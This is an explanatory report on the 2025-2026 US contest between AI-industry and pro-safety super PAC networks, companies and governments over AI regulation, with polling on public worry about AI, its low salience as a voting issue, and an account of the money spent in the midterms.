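# How AI companies, campaigners and governments compete for public opinion, and what it shows about popular leverage

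## Who is competing for public opinion on AI, and what would this test?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), their investors, campaign groups and governments disagree about how strictly to regulate the technology, and since 2025 they have increasingly taken that disagreement to the public. In the United States, where most of the documented contests have taken place, they have bought advertising, founded political committees and backed candidates. They argue over whether developers must publish their safety procedures, whether individual states may write AI laws, and where to allow the data centres that run AI models.

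The competition raises the general political question of whether divisions among powerful groups give the public any power. Elite division means a dispute among people or organisations with great power or wealth in which each side may gain from outside support. Popular leverage means the ability of ordinary people to make those who hold power act differently from how they otherwise would. The leverage hypothesis is that elite division produces popular leverage. It could easily be false, because both sides might spend years polling voters and advertising to them without changing any decision.

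People ask this about AI in particular because automation threatens an older source of leverage, which is withholding work. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, but an employer who can use machines instead can wait it out. Under full automation, a hypothetical economy in which machines do all the work that those in power need done, including administration and the use of force, neither a general strike nor a mutiny would harm the powerful. Disputes among the powerful might then be the only leverage ordinary people had left, and it is an open question whether those disputes would still help them.

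For now the older kind of leverage survives even inside AI companies, because they still need employees, which a fully automated company would not. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pressed its head of global affairs at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's links with a political committee that its president funds. On June 1 the company published a statement distancing itself from the committee.

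### The money and the legal prize

Much of the campaigning runs through two kinds of American organisation, super PACs and non-profits known by their tax-code number, 501(c)(4). Companies may not give money to candidates for federal office, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, notes in its account of its own political giving. They may, however, give to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, while 501(c)(4)s need not. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, such a non-profit can run advertisements that name a candidate and judge the candidate's record on AI. As long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it need only file an annual return with the tax authorities stating the total it raised.

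Two networks dominate the AI contest, and each combines several super PACs with a non-profit of this type. The Leading the Future network, which began in August 2025, favours light regulation. The Public First network formed some months later to oppose it. When a non-profit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the non-profit as the donor, so the original donors stay hidden. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the pro-regulation side for this practice.

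This makes the totals hard to establish. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced that they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, while the lead super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. On the other side, Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its best-known donor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had contributed only $20 million of that. Most of the rest came from donors the public could not identify.

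The networks' main fight is over preemption, a federal rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Congress has stalled on AI, so the states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, according to 404 Media. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. 404 Media also reports that a provision in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025, with opposition from both parties.

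Leading the Future asks for a "national regulatory framework", a phrase NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, was set up to run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Public First's supporters want a federal framework too. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the network in February, it listed among the network's priorities a robust federal framework and opposition to preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The two sides therefore disagree about what a federal law must contain before it overrides state laws, which is a narrower dispute than their advertising might suggest.

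### The contestants

The table lists the main contestants. Its information on the two networks comes from Citation Needed's profiles *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which are part of a tracker of political money run by the independent researcher Molly White. Meta's sums come from Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which repeats figures from a *New York Times* report. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

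| Contestant | Main backers | Aim | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million together); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Super PACs: Leading the Future, Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans), Building the Future (for data centres). Non-profit: Build American AI |
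| Public First network | Anthropic ($40 million, barred from election use); some Anthropic staff; undisclosed donors | Stronger safeguards; no preemption without them | Super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Non-profit: Public First Action |
| Meta's committees | Meta ($65 million, of which it took back $25 million) | State politicians who share Meta's policy priorities | American Technology Excellence Project; a separate committee for California |
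| OpenAI | The company itself | Federal law that follows certain state laws | Lobbying, endorsing bills, public statements |
| Anthropic | The company itself | Compulsory testing, and government power to block dangerous models | Lobbying, gifts to Public First Action, policy proposals |
| Independent safety and watchdog groups | Non-profits outside the two networks, such as the Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen and the Midas Project | Tougher rules for technology companies; less corporate money in politics | Open letters, investigations, tracking of spending |
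| White House | The Trump administration; Innovation Council Action, a non-profit that the White House adviser David Sacks backs | Support for the president's AI agenda | A scorecard of lawmakers; a voluntary accord with companies |
| State governments | Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois, among others | Rules for frontier developers while Congress has none | Statutes |

A good part of this competition is between AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and capital, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. White told NPR that the political antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition". WYSU carried the NPR report, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), with a note that Anthropic helps fund NPR.

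Both companies keep some distance from the networks, though in each case that distance is open to dispute. In its June statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and that no outside group spoke for it. But Transformer obtained text messages in which the director of Build American AI named OpenAI as one of the funders of his work and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future denies ever receiving money from OpenAI. The documents support the denial on donations, but how much influence OpenAI had is less clear, because its head of global affairs advised on the network's creation.

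Anthropic's case is nearly the reverse. The company gives openly, but on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* drew wider attention to this restriction. Even so, a gift that pays for a non-profit's public education can free other donors' money for campaigning. People at the company have also given to the network's election arm. Transformer's tally of federal filings shows $3.15 million from Anthropic employees to the Public First super PAC, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a $1 million gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

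Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would serve its own business, and Sacks has accused it of trying to bring in AI regulation through the back door of Democratic states. Anthropic replied in February that effective governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The leverage hypothesis does not depend on who is right. A company that wants regulation for selfish reasons still has cause to seek voters' support, though its motives affect the kind of regulation it offers them.

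The camps also change position and disagree internally. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. Transformer found that by June 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor, the New York legislator Alex Bores. OpenAI had meanwhile moved towards supporting the stronger state laws as models for federal ones, while Andreessen Horowitz, the network's other source of money, had long opposed state legislation. Brockman has since reportedly cancelled a further $25 million donation. The large donors also differ at state level. In California, Google joins Meta among them, and technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money going to outside groups in legislative races, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

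### Why a divided elite might need an audience

*Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, E. E. Schattschneider's presidential address to the American Political Science Association (Schattschneider, 1957), gives the classic reason to expect quarrelling elites to turn to the public. Schattschneider argued that the result of a conflict depends heavily on its scope, meaning who takes part. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. The losing side therefore has an interest in drawing more people in, while the winning side has an interest in keeping the conflict private. In his account, pressure politics begins when "the losers in a private conflict" find their situation intolerable and appeal to public authority.

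In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he makes the argument with the example of a street fight. The crowd that gathers is as likely as not to settle the outcome, and it almost never divides evenly between the fighters. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, quotes this line from the book in its entry *Schattschneider*: "The people are powerless if the political enterprise is not competitive." That is close to a negative version of the leverage hypothesis. It makes competition necessary for popular power, but he did not claim that any sort of competition would be enough.

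He had in mind competition between political parties. He distrusted pressure groups because the poor hardly figure in them, and the AI networks are pressure groups. Each network also funds candidates in both parties, so a voter cannot take a side in their dispute by choosing a party. Party competition over technology did grow in 2026, but on a different question from the one that divides the networks. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, nearly all of them from the Democratic side. It had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for that message and has an interest in making it look successful, but so large an increase is hard to explain by generous counting.

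Schattschneider also held that defining the alternatives is the greatest power in politics. In the debate over AI, some candidates in 2026 called for a pause on building data centres. The priorities that Anthropic listed for Public First Action do not include a pause, and Leading the Future has a super PAC whose purpose is to support data centres. Two rich rivals may therefore compete for people's support without either offering what those people want.

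In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) examines how public attention affects business power, using the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, and organised managers usually got the ones they wanted. Their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them mattered much more than campaign donations. In the concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it. Politicians can therefore safely ignore a large majority in favour of regulating AI if the issue's salience is low.

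Evidence from the United States supports this. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had taken a position, and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Attention does not always hurt business, though. Culpepper's later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), cites a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations stayed united, presented the tax as a killer of small firms and helped turn the public against it.

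Division among firms weakens that kind of campaign, as a British example in Culpepper's article shows. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose structural reforms on the large banks, each bank stopped defending their common interests and argued for its own. Governments can play firms off against one another in such conditions. But in that case the state had the leverage. For voters to share in it, ministers have to believe that voters are watching, which in Culpepper's account depends on news media that give most people roughly the same news. In 2021 he doubted that the media would continue to do so.

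Anthropic's stated reasons for giving fit both theories. In February it complained that "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side, as someone losing a private fight might. In July, when it announced a second $20 million, Anthropic (2026) described the donation as one way to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. Leading the Future's strategy fits less neatly. Fortune (2025) reported at the group's launch that it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Sledge describes the Fairshake method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. That method relies on voters, but they don't have to care about AI, or even know that AI is why they are seeing the advertisement.

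### Four criteria

A documented case must meet four criteria to support the leverage hypothesis. Many cases will meet only some, and these support a weaker claim.

1. Rivals pay to shape opinion. The money has to go towards changing what people think about AI or how much they care about it. Advertising that defeats a candidate over some other subject, as a warning to the rest of Congress, treats voters as a weapon and asks nothing of them on AI.

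2. Opinion changes a decision. The decision might be a law, a building permit, a contract or a company's policy, and there must be some reason to think it would otherwise have gone differently. Polls do not show this, and election results alone do not either. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported, and most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers, by the count of White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Both facts concern who will decide.

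3. The change goes against the better-funded side. If the richer side gets its way, its money explains the result at least as well as public pressure does. Between the two networks the richer side is probably Leading the Future, which with its affiliates announced a total of more than $140 million after the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, against the $80 million that Public First Action announced in June. Hidden donations on both sides make the comparison a rough one.

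4. Division among the powerful helped to cause it. This is the hardest to establish, because the public may come to care about AI through electricity bills or lost jobs, without help from any company. The most useful comparison is with disputes in which the companies want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both need data centres. If residents stop one from being built, they have shown popular leverage, but they have shown it against an industry that was not divided on the point.

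## What does the public think about AI, and how much does it affect votes?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want the government to restrain it, but very few choose a candidate for that reason. Pollsters can measure the unease fairly well but have much more trouble measuring its effect on votes. This is partly why the two sides could disagree about whether AI had mattered in the same 2026 election.

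### What people think

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

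Many people also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, though the share varies with the question asked. Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October 2026 found that 62% of registered voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

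The figure was much lower when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 27% said it was, Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. It is easier to tell a pollster that something concerns you than that you expect it to happen. But wording may not explain the whole gap, because The Argument interviewed voters between May 29 and June 3, before the warnings from AI executives that preceded the other three polls.

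Wording has less effect on whether opinion is negative or positive overall. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Wording did change the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer if the pollster offers one. In the Pew Research Center's June 22–28 survey, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

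CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation. On the general question of regulation, the public is therefore closer to the Public First network than to Leading the Future. Polls like these cannot settle whether the rules should be state or federal, which is what the networks mostly fight about.

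American opinion about AI differs from opinion in most of the world. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern in a 37-country Gallup study published in September. More adults were positive than negative in 34 of those countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). A 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos in 2026 found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reported that 35% of Americans described AI's present effect on society as negative and 10% as positive. American evidence about public pressure on AI companies may carry over to other worried countries, but it is a poor guide to places where most people welcome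 the technology.

Worry and use have also grown together. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to the summary in AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive one (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*). Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society. Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily users also tended to be more fearful, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

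One explanation is that people use AI for small tasks and fear it in large ones. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make an unsupervised final decision on hiring, loans or parole. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the research, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Whatever the reason, AI companies have so far been gaining customers among people who think AI is bad for the country, so anyone who wants to turn that distrust into pressure probably needs some channel other than the market.

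### What has changed opinion

The largest recorded change in opinion came before the political campaigns, as neither network existed until 2025. Pew has asked Americans the same question about concern and excitement over AI since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

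Answers to questions about specific harms shifted later. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025 (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)). Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share fearing for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*. In a separate survey series by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten adults in 2026 thought that AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reported. Gallup says attitudes cooled after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults.

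Advertising probably didn't cause that souring, because the large AI campaign of 2025, the industry's push for preemption, argued for lighter rules. Growing contact with AI is a more likely cause. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily personal use rising from 14% of adults in April 2025 to 21% in November, and daily use at work from 15% to 23%. But the polls show only that use and worry rose at the same time.

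The events of summer 2026 are harder to assess. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down improving their models. He urged every frontier developer to act as though a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had happened to them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Hashim and colleagues reported that in the same week security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its technical secrets.

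Had all this alarmed large numbers of new people, the share who think AI is moving too fast should have been higher in September than in spring. It was not, at least not visibly:

- In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).
- In mid-May the figure was 71% in a poll by YouGov.
- In mid-September it was half of voters in the poll that Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported.
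- In late September it was AP-NORC's 64%.

These figures come from different pollsters, so comparing them could miss a change of several points. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, and leaving them out raises its 63% to 75%, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* did report that worry was growing, based on its poll of September 18–21.

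The gap between the parties does seem to have widened. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll, taken after Trump's attack, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap went from 5 points to 22, which is a lot for a difference in method between the two pollsters to produce. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar change over a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, and by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

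If some voters were following their party's leaders, the effect of the incidents on public opinion cannot be separated from the effect of the politics around them. The public heard about an incident along with a dispute between executives who wanted to slow down and a president who did not. Division among elites therefore shaped some of what people heard, but it could strengthen or weaken popular leverage. A party split gives Democrats a reason to campaign on AI, but it also means Republican legislators have less to fear from their own voters.

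Neither party had a secure advantage on AI before the election. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published two weeks later, independents sided with the Democrats.

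### How many people vote on it

Pollsters measure salience by asking people to choose among issues, and the result depends heavily on how many choices they allow. The table shows the main figures from 2026. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos figures, and Jain reports the figure from The Argument. The last figure comes from Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him.

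| Poll | What people chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national, October | The most important issue for their vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5%, including data centres (joint 19th; the economy came first with 22%) |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states, October | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, late October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
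| The Argument, May–June | Their two most important issues | 6% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |

These numbers are very small compared with those in the opinion polls. In the early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than the 60% who said so of illegal immigration. A few weeks later, only 3% named AI as the country's main problem. The Argument's poll found a similar gap within a single sample. In that poll, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but a quarter of all respondents thought so and still left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly must have had some other reason, such as jobs.

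Polls that ask a less demanding question get very different results. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. This is compatible with Siena's half a percent, because a voter may call many issues important and still decide on the price of food. Similarly, the 71% who told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails may still vote for a candidate who does not, if they like that candidate for other reasons.

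The low figures may miss an indirect effect. Hashim and colleagues argued before the election that AI fed into wider concerns about corruption, job losses and electricity bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's post-election panel that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt the world was slipping out of their control. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that their main issue is the cost of living. AI may have influenced that person's vote, but a politician could satisfy them with cheaper electricity without changing how frontier developers are regulated.

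The midterm results do not settle how much AI affects votes. In *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, Curi (2026) presented the outcome as a revolt against technology companies. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the vote rated as AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But Republicans already tended to support data centres, so an election that goes badly for them will remove many boosters whatever voters think of AI. Comparing boosters and sceptics of the same party in similar districts would be a better test. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

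### Could a small group decide an election?

Before the election, industry groups argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, replied that winning in politics means "stitching together intense voters", however few of them there are. The polls are compatible with either view, and both sides have an interest in the answer, since Carson raises money on the promise that AI as an issue can win elections and the industry would like candidates to believe that it cannot.

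Suppose 100,000 people vote and the winner gets 51,000 votes to the loser's 49,000, a margin of two points. Suppose also that AI was the only issue that decided the votes of 1,000 of the winner's supporters, or 1% of all voters.

- If all 1,000 would otherwise have voted for the loser, the result without AI would have been 50,000 each. The group has just turned a tie into a win.
- If they would otherwise have stayed at home, the winner would still have won by 50,000 to 49,000.
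- If half of them would have backed the winner anyway, for other reasons, only 500 votes moved. Without AI the result would have been 50,500 to 49,500.

Real groups are also unlikely to agree completely. If AI decided the votes of 500 people, and moved 350 towards the winner and 150 towards the loser, the net gain would be 200 votes. Each switched vote adds one to one side and takes one from the other, so the margin would change by 400 votes, or 0.4 points. A 1% group of that kind decides only extremely close races. At the 3% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a net switch by a third of the group would be enough to overturn a two-point margin. At Siena's national figure of under 0.5%, even a unanimous group could not overturn it.

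Carson's argument is stronger where fewer people vote. If the same 1,000 people all vote in a party primary with 20,000 voters, they are 5% of the electorate and could in principle reverse a lead of almost ten points. The argument is also stronger if people who vote on AI join other intense groups behind one candidate, as his word "stitching" implies.

Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among the top five issues for most voters but have enough single-issue supporters to swing elections. The comparison is only partly apt, because voters who care most about abortion usually know which party to choose. On AI, nearly four in ten adults trusted neither party, and both networks funded candidates from both parties. People who vote mainly on AI are also so few that it is almost impossible to measure which way they vote, since half a percent of a 1,000-person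 poll is five respondents.

Even if a small group does not decide an election, it can have an effect if candidates think that it might. According to Gizmodo, The Washington Post found that candidates in 40% of races listed AI or data centres as an issue on their websites, and Democrats spent more on advertisements about technology and AI than about crime. Candidates may be mistaken about what moves votes, and some of this activity was a response to the networks' money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued in June that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue by spending so much to influence the debate. The Siena polls loosely fit that idea, since AI ranked a little higher in battleground states, where campaigns advertise most. But the numbers are far too small to show that the spending was the cause.

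## What did the AI super PACs get for their money in 2026?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on candidates for Congress in 2026. Most of those candidates won, largely in seats they would have won anyway. In the few competitive general-election races, Leading the Future's candidates lost and Public First had mixed results. More than a quarter of the money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, whose winner publicly rejected both networks.

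### The model: Fairshake in 2024

Leading the Future took its method of punishing critics and rewarding friends from the crypto industry's Fairshake, which used it in the 2024 election. Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Crypto groups spent $40.1 million on Brown's 2024 race and about $10 million each to help two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

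The method depends on legislators' fear of being the next target. A super PAC can afford to attack only a few of them in any election, but the rest do not know who will be next, so one expensive defeat can influence hundreds who never face an advertisement. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Congress also made progress on a second bill that the large crypto companies wanted.

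Fairshake may not have caused Brown's defeat, since Republicans did well across the country that year, but it only needed legislators to believe that it had in order to influence them. A public failure can therefore lose such a group some of its influence as well as the seat. After Brown won a seat back in 2026 despite $64 million of crypto money against him, White (2026) argued in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that lawmakers had much less reason to be scared of Fairshake.

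Leading the Future copied Fairshake's separate committees for each party and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the intended message is that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input should expect Leading the Future to attack them. Public First promises to support such politicians. Kovacevich also thought that Leading the Future would not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws. If he is right, the division between the companies created the spending contest.

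### How much money there was

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Much of that must have been pledges, because The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the super PAC had raised just over $50 million by the end of 2025. It raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Together, these sums roughly match the $75.8 million that Citation Needed recorded for the network's three main super PACs by summer. The rest of the $140 million that the network had announced was either money for the non-profit or unpaid pledges.

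Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future then reported no new donations from July to September. By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million for and against candidates. Subtracting that from $75.8 million would leave about $47 million, but accounts of what it had left range from just over $20 million to $34 million. So between $13 million and $27 million went on other things, such as staff, consultants, polling or gifts to allied groups. Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Matt Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, says that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

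By summer, Public First's three super PACs had raised $9.2 million but spent $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed. Most of the difference seems to have come from the network's non-profit, Public First Action. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the non-profit gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter alone to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC that supports Democrats. Named donors to the Public First super PAC in that quarter were mostly people who work in AI, including employees of Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

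The nearly $10 million from the non-profit Public First Action should not include Anthropic's gifts, which the group is not allowed to spend on elections. The money must have come from other donors, who remain anonymous. Outsiders cannot check this because the group does not publish detailed enough accounts.

Leading the Future had more money, but it did not spend more on candidates. By late June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to a Transformer count that Rogelberg cites. At the end of that month, Leading the Future's lead committee alone held $31.5 million, while Public First's three super PACs together held about $2 million.

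Published totals for the whole contest vary widely because they count different things. Most count independent expenditures, meaning a super PAC's spending for or against a named candidate. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker also records transfers between committees. Adding these transfers to the expenditures would count some money twice, once when Leading the Future passed it to an affiliate and again when the affiliate bought an advertisement.

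Other counts cover fewer groups or stop at an earlier date. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, supplied figures for an NPR report published in June. Michigan Public ran it as *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and WYSU (2026) ran it with updated numbers. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) uses White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which is also the source of the $79 million figure. The largest figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which counts everything donors gave, including money not yet spent.

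| Date (2026) | Source | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | OpenSecrets, in Michigan Public | $16.6 million | Public First's super PACs, races for Congress |
| Late June | Transformer, in Rogelberg | Over $50 million | AI-related super PACs on both sides |
| End of June | CNBC | At least $44 million | The two main networks, 40 candidates |
| July 14 | OpenSecrets, in WYSU | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, races for Congress |
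| Mid-August | Tech Influence Watch, in Jenkins | $55.5 million | AI-focused super PACs, federal races |
| September 29 | Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits |
| October 29 | Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only |
| November 3 | White | $79 million | All AI super PACs, for and against candidates in 68 House and Senate seats |

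The $79 million therefore includes smaller groups outside the two networks, and it covers primaries and the general election. It leaves out state races, lobbying, overheads and most of what the non-profits spend on issue advertising. White calculates that $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans. This split may be misleading, because an attack on one Democrat in a primary counts as help for the other Democrats in the race, so the Democratic figure must include the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in New York.

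### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought each other directly in one large contest, the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was vacating. The 12th district is so Democratic that the primary effectively chooses its representative. Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, faced rivals including his assembly colleague Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg of the Kennedy family, and the lawyer George Conway.

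Leading the Future attacked Bores because he had pushed for a version of the RAISE Act with stricter reporting duties and larger penalties, even though it endorsed the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken both provisions before she signed it, CNBC reported. Other legislators could take the attack on Bores as a warning about how far to go.

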